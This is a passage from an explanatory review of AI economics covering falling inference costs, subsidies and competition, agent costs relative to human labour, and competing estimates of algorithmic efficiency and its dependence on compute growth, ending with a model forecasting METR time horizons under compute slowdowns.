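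Prices per token also don't reflect increases in the number of tokens used. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason for their lower figures, along with a later starting date and many more models per benchmark. In their earlier analysis, the price of input tokens, which the user supplies, fell almost twice as fast as the price of output tokens, which the model writes. Reasoning models write many output tokens, so an average weighted towards input tokens makes them look cheaper than they are. The 2026 study avoids these problems by measuring cost per question, and it supersedes the 2025 range.

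### The price of AI across the whole market

The cheapest model at a given score may not be the one people buy. To study the wider market, economists use a hedonic index, which estimates how price depends on quality across many products and then tracks the price of constant quality. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that its index fell 71% a year, or about 3.4x, from February 2024 to October 2026. The index gives more weight to heavily used models and adjusts for speed and other features as well as capability. The average price customers paid per token fell only 17% a year.

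*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that the price per token fell about 40% a year, or 1.7x, from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. The estimate combines posted prices with a capability scale built from 64 benchmarks. Existing models barely changed in price, and almost all of the decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. Half of the decline occurred in two months, February and September 2025.

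Zhu also found that old benchmarks can distort the estimated price decline. Six of the nine benchmarks Zhu could test showed signs that their questions had leaked into training data. Dropping all six left the ranking of models almost unchanged but made the estimated decline much smaller under two of three statistical treatments. A small model trained on the test questions will reach a high score more cheaply than its real ability would allow. This could inflate any estimate of how fast the cost of a fixed score falls, including Epoch AI's.

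Zhu could not establish any decline in the price of a completed task. However, the token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so the result does not contradict the 13x estimate. The hedonic indexes also differ in that they measure what sellers charge for general ability.

### Whether subsidies explain falling prices

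AI companies have raised a great deal of money from investors and may be selling inference below cost. The economist Nils Lehr made this objection in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, and expected the cost curve to be much flatter if companies' losses were added to prices.

A fixed percentage subsidy lowers every price without changing how fast prices fall. Subsidies would have to keep growing to create the trend. Suppose sellers broke even in 2023, and their costs then fell 5x a year while prices fell 13x. Prices would cover 38% of costs after one year and only 6% after three. Subsidies could plausibly explain some of the trend, but probably not most of it over three years.

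Open models provide a more direct check. A company that hosts someone else's model does not have to recover the cost of training it, and has less reason to sell at a loss when customers can get the same model elsewhere. In Gundlach and colleagues' sample of efficient models, prices for open models still fell about 4.6x a year, after the researchers removed zero-price offers that they took to be promotions. The check is not conclusive, because hosts may also have investors willing to fund losses.

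Zhu and *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* both report that a model's price hardly changes after release, which is further evidence against a growing subsidy. The cost of serving the model should drop as chips and software improve, so the seller's margin on it should widen. However, list prices leave out discounts and monthly subscriptions, where subsidies may be larger.

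Competition may contribute more to falling prices than subsidies do. Based on a comparison of all models with open ones, thinner margins could account for about 1.15x a year of the decline on GPQA Diamond and 2.5x on AIME. This effect is limited because margins can shrink only until prices reach cost. Extending the 13x rate for many years therefore means assuming that the technical factors will speed up to make up the difference.

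### Record scores are getting more expensive

The cost of running the best available model has risen. In the data from Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of achieving a record score on GPQA Diamond, AIME or SWE-bench Verified grew 3x to 18x a year. The average cost of running a benchmark, regardless of score, stayed flat or rose. Some runs of SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars, and OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

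Longer reasoning explains some of this, but the highest price per token has also risen. GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in 2020, while o1-pro, a later reasoning model, cost $150 per million input tokens, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). Over the same period, the median price across models fell sharply, to less than $0.50 per million tokens by early 2026.

Cost at a fixed score and cost at the frontier can move in opposite directions because the frontier is a different score each year:

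growth in frontier cost = growth in inference needed for a record ÷ fall in cost at a fixed score

Reasoning models do better on many tasks the more a user spends on running them, and each level of performance soon becomes cheaper. If inference gets 10x cheaper in a year but the next record takes 100x as much inference, that record costs 10x as much as the last one. Ben Cottier, who worked on Epoch AI's 2025 estimates, discussed both trends in a talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*.

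To find out how much of the progress came from higher spending, Gundlach and colleagues compared the trend in scores before and after adjusting for cost. Among the efficient models, GPQA Diamond scores improved about half as fast with cost held constant as they did without the adjustment. The effect was smaller for the other two benchmarks, where record scores rose 12% to 14% faster than the cost-adjusted trend.

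The record-setting models themselves provide much less evidence, since the sample contained only seven for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other benchmarks. For GPQA Diamond, adding cost to the regression on those seven left the time trend unchanged and gave cost an effect close to zero. Time and cost rise together among the record-setting models, which is the same collinearity that made Wright's law so hard to separate from Moore's.

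### Ord and Denain on the burden of inference

METR's time horizons don't account for the cost of running an AI system. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that this is a major omission. If developers use larger models and more tokens to get longer tasks done, the length of those tasks could rise exponentially while the cost of completing them rises just as fast or faster.

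Ord noted that in seven years the models' parameter counts had grown about 4,000-fold and the tokens they generated per task about 100,000-fold. Together, these would mean that compute per task grew 17x a year, and cost about 11x a year at the recent rate of chip improvement. Time horizons grew only about 3.6x a year over METR's whole record. The 11x figure is an upper bound, because many parameters in newer models are inactive and better software makes fuller use of each chip. Ord acknowledged the massive efficiencies researchers had found, but thought it plausible that the cost of peak performance had still grown exponentially.

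A better measure is an agent's hourly rate, which is its cost for a task divided by the time a person would need. *GD Roundup 4* reports Ord's finding that this rate appeared to be rising. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, Ord added that time horizons might keep growing partly through higher spending on inference, since a benchmark that ignores cost would barely show the problem.

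Ord also argued that inference is a worse kind of expense than training. A developer trains a model once and spreads the cost over all its users, but pays for inference every time someone uses it. If a new ability needs 30 times as many tokens, every use of it costs 30 times as much.

Replying to Ord in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, Jean-Stanislas Denain agreed with much of the analysis but thought Ord had overstated how long the burden would last, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. Denain also questioned Ord's pessimism about reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models. There is little public data on how well it scales, and developers have probably made it much more efficient since o1 and o3.

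Denain's first point matters more the faster the cost of reaching a fixed score falls. At 13x a year, a 30-fold increase in cost would disappear in 16 months, and at 5x a year it would take a little over two years. Ord could accept this and still be right about the frontier, where users want each new ability as soon as it appears and pay the high price again with every advance. Denain's reply is stronger for work that can wait a year or two.

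### What agents cost compared with people

In METR's data on agent runs, the ratio of the agent's cost to the cost of human labour at each frontier model's 50% time horizon has not increased from one model to the next. Among the tasks that models complete, longer tasks do not have higher ratios than shorter ones. Time horizons still double about every three months when the agent's cost is capped at 1/32 of the human cost. These data therefore do not support the idea that longer time horizons come from paying ever more per hour of work.

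The disagreement with Ord may come partly from measuring cost at different points. Ord was concerned with the cost of peak performance. Extra spending on a task usually has diminishing returns, so an agent pushed to its peak has a much higher hourly rate than one that stops as soon as it has finished.

The dollar cost of using AI can also rise steeply while its ratio to the human cost stays constant, because the human cost grows with the length of the task. The invented figures below assume that people earn $100 an hour, time horizons grow 10x a year and the cost of a fixed level of ability falls 13x a year.

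| | Year 0 | Year 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task the best agent can do | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Human cost of that task | $100 | $1,000 |
| Best agent's cost for that task | $10 | $100 |
| Best agent's cost as a share of human cost | 10% | 10% |
| Cheapest agent's cost for a 1-hour task | $10 | $0.77 |

In the same year, the cost of the longest possible task rises tenfold, the agent's hourly rate stays at $10, and the cost of a one-hour task falls 13-fold. The limit of 1/32 of human cost also scales with task length, so a ten-hour task gets ten times the budget of a one-hour task. The result therefore does not show that time horizons would keep growing on a fixed budget per task.

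The comparison is uneven in other ways. METR averages the times of people who succeeded at a task, as its researcher David Rein explained in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the human cost. Failures also raise the cost of using an agent. At its 50% time horizon, an agent fails half the time, so a buyer who pays for every attempt spends about twice the cost of a single attempt per success, plus the cost of checking the work.

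If the hourly rate does start to rise, as Ord fears, agents will be able to complete longer tasks than it is worth paying them to do. An agent that costs 10% as much as a person would become more expensive than the person in about two years if its relative cost tripled annually. The delay before each new ability became affordable could still be short. If a task cost three times the human wage when an agent first managed it, the cost would match the wage after about five months if it fell 13-fold a year, or eight months if it fell 5-fold. Those rates come mostly from short questions in science, mathematics and games. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for software tasks is so uncertain that it is compatible with no fall at all.

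## Whether algorithmic efficiency depends on compute growth

Better algorithms make both training and inference cheaper. Researchers usually infer algorithmic efficiency from the part of a model's performance that compute can't explain. Economists estimate technology's contribution to economic growth in a similar way, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

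Analysts calculate algorithmic efficiency using a scaling law, a formula for how performance improves when developers add compute without changing their methods. They use the formula to estimate a model's effective compute from its performance, then divide by the compute the model actually used. They therefore attribute everything the scaling law leaves out to algorithms, including better training data. Errors also affect the result, so overestimating the new model's compute by 50% makes its efficiency come out a third too low. Because efficiency is calculated from compute and performance, it is partly linked to both by definition. Researchers need to know whether efficiency would have grown as fast if compute had grown more slowly.

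### The estimate for 2012 to 2023

The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 evaluations of models published between 2012 and 2023 on three standard collections of text. Each evaluation gave a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. They combined the loss with the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the publication year Y, and fitted this equation:

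loss = (A ÷ N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Without the exponential terms, this is an ordinary scaling law in which loss falls as models and datasets grow. The exponential terms lower the loss of newer models trained with the same resources, as if N and D had each grown by a constant factor every year. The logarithm of that factor is b/β for data and a/α for parameters. The rate for data is high when loss falls quickly with time (large b) or when it would take much more data to get the same improvement (small β). Because training compute is proportional to N × D, the growth rate of compute efficiency is the sum of the two rates.

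Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the model. Overall, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.8x a year, with an interval of 1.5x to 64x. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 6.1 months.

Ho and colleagues' results imply a 22,000-fold gain from better algorithms when projected over 2014 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so it accounts for slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. They advised caution about the 22,000-fold figure because they had not observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. They also warned that some innovations might help large models much more than small ones. Their data could not settle whether this was so, because versions of the equation in which α and β changed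 over time predicted unseen models almost as well as the preferred one.

### Separating compute from time

The equation treats scale and time as separate causes, but both rose throughout the period, so they are collinear. In a simplified version,

capability = k × ln(compute) + b × time

If compute grows steadily, the data show only the combined yearly gain from compute and algorithms. The larger the k an analyst assumes, the more of that gain they will credit to compute rather than algorithms.

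Real data contain more information than this, because companies train models of many sizes in the same year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argued that this variation can also be misleading. Ho and colleagues' equation assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms in any given year. In practice, some developers have better algorithms than others, and they choose how much to scale up after seeing how well their algorithms work in small experiments.

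The direction of the resulting bias depends on whether developers with better algorithms train on more or less data than their rivals. If they train on more, the regression attributes to data some of the improvement that came from algorithms, so the estimate of β is too high and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. But a developer with better algorithms might beat its rivals with less data, which would make the estimate of β too low and the estimate of algorithmic progress too high.

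Whitfill simulated how large the errors could be, using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data and setting true progress at 45% a year. The regression estimate was 16.5% a year when the correlation between dataset size and hidden algorithmic quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much developers differ in quality, which Whitfill had to assume.

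Experiments that hold algorithms fixed suggest that the bias makes estimated progress too fast. They put β at around 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. The rate of progress is b/β, so if β is nine times too small, the rate is nine times too high. This rate is the logarithm of yearly growth, so correcting the whole estimate would reduce growth from 2.8x a year to about 1.12x. Whitfill called this a first-pass argument, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset.

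Anson Ho, who led the 2024 paper, called the criticism potentially devastating in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), but still thought efficiency was growing severalfold a year. One reason was that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Ho calculated that this difference implies efficiency growth of 2x to 5x a year. The comparison avoids estimating β from a mixed group of developers, but one pair of models and one test can't establish a general rate.

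### Holding the training recipe fixed

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the effects of compute and algorithms using the statistical method behind the ECI. They estimated k, which captures the effect of compute alone, by comparing models within families of Meta's Llama models that shared algorithms and data but differed in compute. They then attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods. If better methods add Δb to capability each year, efficiency grows by a factor of e^(Δb/k) per year.

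Their central estimate was 6x a year, but the estimate depended heavily on which family they used. The table gives their results and the yearly gain that each k implies from a fivefold increase in compute (k × ln 5).

| Family used to estimate k | k | Gain from 5x compute | Gain from better methods | Efficiency growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 5x |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 4x |
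| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 20x |

In every row, the gains from compute and from better methods add up to 0.58 or 0.59 units a year, close to the observed rise in frontier capability of 0.55 units a year. The data therefore constrain the total much better than how it divides between compute and methods. Including statistical uncertainty, the estimates of efficiency growth ranged from 1x to 50x a year.

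Other methods gave equally scattered results. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated k from all models at once and got efficiency growth of 2.7x a year at the capability frontier. They expected this estimate to be too low, because larger models also tend to have better algorithms. An ordinary regression on compute and release date gave 20x a year. All of these methods assume that k stays constant over time, so that new algorithms help equally at every scale. The researchers did not have enough data to test that assumption.

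### Experiments with old and new algorithms

A more direct approach is to train models with old and new methods and compare them, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They measured the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match an old one. Earlier work had mostly treated this gain as a single number for each innovation, but they allowed it to vary with the amount of compute.

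They began with ablations, experiments that replace one part of a modern system with an older version. The base model was a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Transformers are the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. For each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer method | Older method | Compute-equivalent gain |
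|---|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each layer | Normalising them afterwards | 1.87x |
| AdamW, a rule for updating parameters | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.67x |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17x |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | Less than 1.05x |

The combined gains were smaller than the product of the individual gains. If the effects multiplied, reversing four of the changes made since 2017 would have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but the measured reduction was only a factor of 1.33. For the full move from the LSTM, the leading design before the Transformer, to a modern Transformer, multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7x improvement, but the measured gain was 7.9x. Gundlach and colleagues compare testing changes individually to putting a Model T engine in a modern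 car. The car may run worse than a complete Model T because the modern parts were designed to work together, so the test exaggerates how much better the new engine is.

They then included estimates from other research for improvements they had not tested: 2x for mixture-of-experts models, 3x for better data and 1.6x for better ways of dividing text into tokens. This brought the total gain to about 76x, about 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated.

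### A gain that grows with compute

To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. Some loss is unavoidable because text is not fully predictable, and they put this part at 1.9. The rest followed a power law for each design, where C is training compute in FLOP:

Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)
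LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows because its exponent is larger. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Setting the two equations equal shows that this advantage grows as roughly the 0.28 power of the LSTM's compute, or the 0.39 power of the Transformer's, so it about doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

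By contrast, reversing four of the refinements made to the Transformer since 2017 left the exponent almost unchanged, at 0.089. Switching from SGD to AdamW also barely changed it. The refinements and AdamW therefore save a roughly constant proportion of compute at every scale in the experiments.

Dividing compute better between model size and data also saves more as scale grows. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. GPT-3, for example, was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. They recommended about 20 tokens per parameter and trained a model called Chinchilla on this principle. The older advice wasted little compute at the scale where Kaplan's team had tested it, but more as models grew. Gundlach and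 colleagues calculated the saving with a formula rather than new training runs. They assumed that developers had followed each recommendation in turn, though the recipe for many models is unknown.

They then extrapolated everything to 1.3×10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model's training compute in 2023.

| Source of gain | Gain at 1.3×10²² FLOP | Grows with compute? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x | Yes |
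| Rebalancing parameters and data | 3.7x | Yes |
| All other changes in the reconstruction | 2.6x | No |
| Combined | About 3,360x | – |

The two changes whose benefits grow with compute account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The combined gain averages 2.1x a year from 2012 to 2023. Over the whole period, it is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000x estimated by Ho and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data, tokenisation and many small innovations could make up the difference. The gap may be larger, because Ho and colleagues' estimate covers only 2014 to 2023. Extending an 8-month halving time back to 2012 would multiply their estimate by eight.

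### Why compute may matter more than time

If researchers had stopped improving algorithms after adopting the Transformer, but companies had kept building larger models, each new model would still be further ahead of an LSTM trained to the same standard. An analyst using the LSTM as a baseline would report steady algorithmic progress even though the algorithms had not changed.

Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a sequence of identical mixture-of-experts Transformers trained on ever more compute. Their efficiency grows about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a constant 2x when measured against ordinary Transformers. The 63% depends on compute growing at its historical rate of about 4.1x a year for notable models. If compute grew about 2x a year, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the same algorithms would appear to improve only 28% a year, and if compute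 stopped growing, they would not appear to improve at all.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that most measured algorithmic progress may come from rising compute rather than a steady flow of discoveries. Causation would then run one way, from compute to efficiency, and the usual division of progress between compute and algorithms would be misleading. If the gains came from using the same algorithms at larger scale, a chip shortage would slow them too, although someone who credits algorithms with half of progress might expect them to continue at the same pace. Discovery would still matter, since scaling up LSTMs would not have produced these gains, but a single discovery could keep raising measured efficiency for years.

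The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho criticised an earlier version of the work for extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. The extrapolation is still about that large because the models in the experiments were tiny. Over that distance, small changes in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain. With the curves anchored at 10¹⁶ FLOP, changing the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction gives a total gain from 485x to 35,860x. The LSTM-to-Transformer switch and the rebalancing still account for most of the gain across this range.

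Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning Transformers than LSTMs at large scale. Better settings for the LSTM could narrow the gap or change its slope. A large gap between SGD and AdamW similarly shrank once researchers found better settings for SGD.

The study covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and only innovations up to 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models. Epoch AI researchers have estimated that these were worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Ho observed in early 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data or post-training would explain this more easily than an old algorithm becoming more valuable with scale.

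### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Efficiency can also mean different things for companies trying to match an existing model and those trying to build a better one. Catch-up efficiency is how quickly the compute needed to match existing performance falls. Frontier efficiency is how much improved methods help leading developers reach a new level of performance with the large amounts of compute they use.

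Catch-up appears to be faster. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, examined models released between 2023 and 2025. For each level on an index of test scores, it identified the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any before them, then fitted a line to their compute over time. The median decline in the compute needed to reach a level was 16x a year. An average using weights the author chose by judgement gave 60x. Taking other research into account, the author expected a decline of about 20x over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

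Ho, Denain and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction. Efficiency grew about 6x a year among models that set capability records and 9x a year among models that set efficiency records.

Estimates of algorithmic progress are very unstable when they track the compute needed to reach a fixed score. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the compute needed to classify images with 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, but at 88% accuracy, which only recent models had reached, it halved every 0.67 months. Comparing just two models can be even more misleading. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that treating this as a monthly trend would imply annual progress of 5 to the power 12, or more than 200 million-fold. More likely, the two companies made different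 choices about how much compute to use.

Catch-up efficiency also depends on compute used at the frontier. One of the quickest ways to match a strong model is to distil it into a smaller one, but someone has to train the strong model first. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's measured ability with only 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train the original. A slowdown at the frontier would therefore eventually leave followers with less to copy. Until then, they could keep closing the gap even if their own compute did not grow.

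### Byrnes's dissent

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) doubts that training algorithms have improved exponentially at all. Byrnes accepts that the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction were important, but thinks all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 probably add up to less than 10x, or around 30% a year. Byrnes attributes the 8-month halving time mostly to a method that counts the Transformer's growing advantage as new progress every year.

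Byrnes relied heavily on Gundlach and colleagues for these figures, so the agreement between them is not independent confirmation. Byrnes also wrote the piece quickly and claimed no expertise in training language models. The piece is most useful for separating kinds of progress that a single growth rate combines. Gains from better data can be large, but they depend on the task. Optimising code for particular chips can save a lot of money, but the savings are limited because no chip can exceed its peak speed.

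Optimisation also creates a risk of counting the same gain twice. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has guessed that algorithmic progress is about 4x a year. Byrnes suspects that this figure includes work needed just to keep larger clusters running well. For example, a company that adds chips to a cluster might see it drop from 60% to 40% of peak speed, because the chips spend longer waiting for data from one another. Engineers who restore it to 60% have made a real 1.5x improvement, but an outside analyst who assumes 60% throughout has already counted that improvement as growth in compute.

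As a check, Byrnes considered nanochat, a small program that trains a model to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73. Training GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000 in 2019, so the cost fell 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggested that cheaper hardware might account for 6x, better learning algorithms for 5x, optimisation for 2.5x and better data for 8x. The three non-hardware factors multiply to 100x, or 1.9x a year. Byrnes chose these numbers to fit the total, so they show that the explanation is possible but do not test it. Cunningham and colleagues used a different measure, the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss, and credited algorithms with a 700-fold reduction between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year.

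Ho also doubts that new algorithms alone could explain the fastest estimates. At 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two have broadly similar designs. Ho thinks better data accounts for much of the difference. Unlike Byrnes, Ho still puts overall progress from algorithms, data and post-training at around 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. Much of their disagreement is therefore about what to include. An AI company can benefit from better data just as much as from a new architecture, but the gains from data may depend on how much it can spend on experts, synthetic data and the larger models that generate it.

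### Algorithms that need compute to work

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues, whose co-authors include Whitfill, show how much the choice of equation matters. The usual model multiplies algorithmic quality A by training compute T to get capability:

C = A × T

In this model, doubling A always doubles C, even if compute never grows. They contrast it with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

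The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T, so better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. The invented values below illustrate this.

| Algorithmic quality (A) | Compute (T) | Capability (C) | Measured efficiency (C ÷ T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 | 50 | 2,500 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 2,500 | 50 |
| 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 100 |

Between the first two rows, compute rises fivefold and algorithms do not change, but an analyst who divides capability by compute would report a fivefold gain in efficiency. In the third row, algorithms become ten times better but capability stays the same, because it cannot exceed 2,500 while compute is fixed at 50. If AI systems automated AI research, a sudden improvement in algorithms would therefore have little effect until companies had built more computing capacity.

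Gundlach's results are clear evidence against the simple product for the change from LSTMs to Transformers. Cunningham and colleagues write that the results conclusively rule it out, which is too strong for experiments on such small models. The results also support a much weaker dependence on compute than in the extreme alternative. In that model, while compute is the limit, a tenfold increase in compute raises measured efficiency tenfold. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage only about doubled.

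Alternatively, researchers may have developed algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. They had little reason to look for methods that would be useful only if it stopped. If compute became scarce for a long time, they might focus on getting more from small training runs, as academic laboratories already do. Economists call this directed technical change, and Cunningham and colleagues raise it as a reason why rapid progress might still be possible on a fixed amount of compute.

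That adjustment might be slow, because researchers also need compute to discover which ideas work. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Henry Josephson reports that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. A small experiment can miss such an improvement or even make it look harmful. A compute shortage would then make existing algorithms of this kind less valuable and new ones harder to find. Methods that researchers can test with little compute would be less affected.

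Measuring efficiency at several levels of compute in the same year would help distinguish these possibilities. New methods would save the same proportion of compute in small and large runs if progress were independent of scale, and a greater proportion in large runs if it depended on scale. To test for directed technical change, researchers would also need to check whether small-scale methods improved faster after compute became scarce.

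## The argument that capability grows in proportion to compute

If algorithmic efficiency depends on compute, slower growth in compute would hold back AI's abilities by slowing both the growth of training runs and the improvement of algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used this idea to model METR's time horizons in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, and concluded that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of time horizons.

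Compute may not keep growing at its past rate, partly because larger investments take longer to complete. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying chips takes about half a year, while building a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years.

### The premises

The argument has four premises:

- A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute.
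- Companies improve algorithms by running experiments, and the compute available for experiments is the only thing that limits how fast they do so.
- Training compute and experimental compute grow at the same rate.
- Time horizons and total research and development (R&D) compute, meaning training and experiments together, both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025.

Whitfill and colleagues call their assumption about experimental compute contestable. They adopted it because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple. They point out that it rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems speed up AI research without more compute. Their forecasts therefore apply unless and until such an acceleration begins.

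The data on constant growth come mainly from OpenAI. The researchers used OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's data to estimate its R&D spending from 2018 to 2025, then converted this into FLOP by guessing which chips it used, what they cost and how fully it used them. On a logarithmic scale, OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons both rise in roughly straight lines with almost the same slope.

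### The derivation

Let Y be the time horizon, A algorithmic efficiency, C training compute and E experimental compute. Each variable's growth rate, written g with a subscript, is the yearly change in its natural logarithm, so a variable with a rate of 1 grows about 2.7-fold a year.

By the first premise, Y is some function of effective compute, A × C. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, which gives

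g_Y = ε × (g_C + g_A)

where ε is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to effective compute. At this stage ε could change as compute grows.

For algorithmic progress, the researchers used a standard economic model of how ideas accumulate, which Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here k is a constant, λ measures the returns to running more experiments, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

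g_A = k × E^λ ÷ A^β

The top of this fraction grows at the rate λ × g_E and the bottom at β × g_A. If the top grows faster, g_A rises, which makes the bottom grow faster until the two rates match. Efficiency growth therefore settles at

g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate g, substituting this into the first equation gives

g_Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

Since g_Y and g were both constant in the data, ε must have been constant too. The time horizon therefore followed a power law and was proportional to effective compute raised to the power ε. If this power law continues to hold, any change in the growth rate of compute will change the growth rate of time horizons in the same proportion.

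The two historical trends support this conclusion less than they may seem to, because any two series that grow steadily have a constant ratio between their growth rates, even if they are unrelated. The claim that compute causes longer time horizons depends on the premises about how models and algorithms improve, so those premises need separate evidence.

### A worked example

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the elasticity ε is 0.454. At this value, ten times as much effective compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long, and doubling the time horizon takes 4.6 times as much effective compute.

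They estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows at a rate of 1.265, or about 3.5x a year. These two numbers imply how fast training compute must grow for time horizons to double every seven months:

growth of time horizon = (12 ÷ 7) × ln 2 = 1.188
growth of effective compute = 1.188 ÷ 0.454 = 2.617
growth of training compute = 2.617 − 1.265 = 1.352

A rate of 1.352 is about 3.9x a year, slightly below Epoch AI's range of 4x to 6x for frontier language models. This comparison isn't an independent check, because the researchers obtained 1.265 by doing the same calculation in reverse. Their figure for algorithms therefore includes better post-training.

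The 95% interval for algorithmic growth runs from 0.667 to 3.614, or from 1.9x to 37x a year. It is wide largely because the calculation divides by an uncertain elasticity, ε. If the other rates in the example are correct, varying ε from 0.24 to 0.59 would produce the whole interval.

In this example λ/β is 1.265 ÷ 1.352, or 0.94, so the elasticity of time horizons to total R&D compute is 0.454 × (1 + 0.94), or 0.88. This is nearly twice ε because it includes the effect of the better algorithms that companies find with more experimental compute. For a company that makes a training run bigger without changing its methods, the elasticity is ε, or 0.454.

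If compute growth halved tomorrow, algorithms would at first keep improving at the old rate, so time horizon growth would fall by only 26%. The rest of the drop would follow as the shortage of experiments slowed algorithmic progress. As g_A nears its new level, the remaining gap halves every ln 2 ÷ (λ × g_E) years, which is about one year if λ is 1 and two years if λ is 0.5. Time spent training and releasing models would add to this delay. Time horizons measured six months after a slowdown could therefore reflect much less than its full effect.

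### The Llama and Qwen test

If ε is constant, models that use the same algorithms should lie on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales, and models with different algorithms should lie on parallel lines. Whitfill and colleagues tested this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families whose models differ in size but were trained with nearly the same methods and data. Comparing models within a family also avoids the selection bias that Whitfill had found in estimates that combine models from different developers.

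METR had not measured time horizons for most of these models, so the researchers inferred them from scores on other benchmarks. They also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does, and recommended giving those results less weight.

They then fitted one slope to all 30 data points, allowing each combination of model family and benchmark to start from a different level. This slope explained 90.6% of the variation within the combinations (an R-squared of 0.906). A value of 1 would mean all the lines were perfectly straight and parallel.

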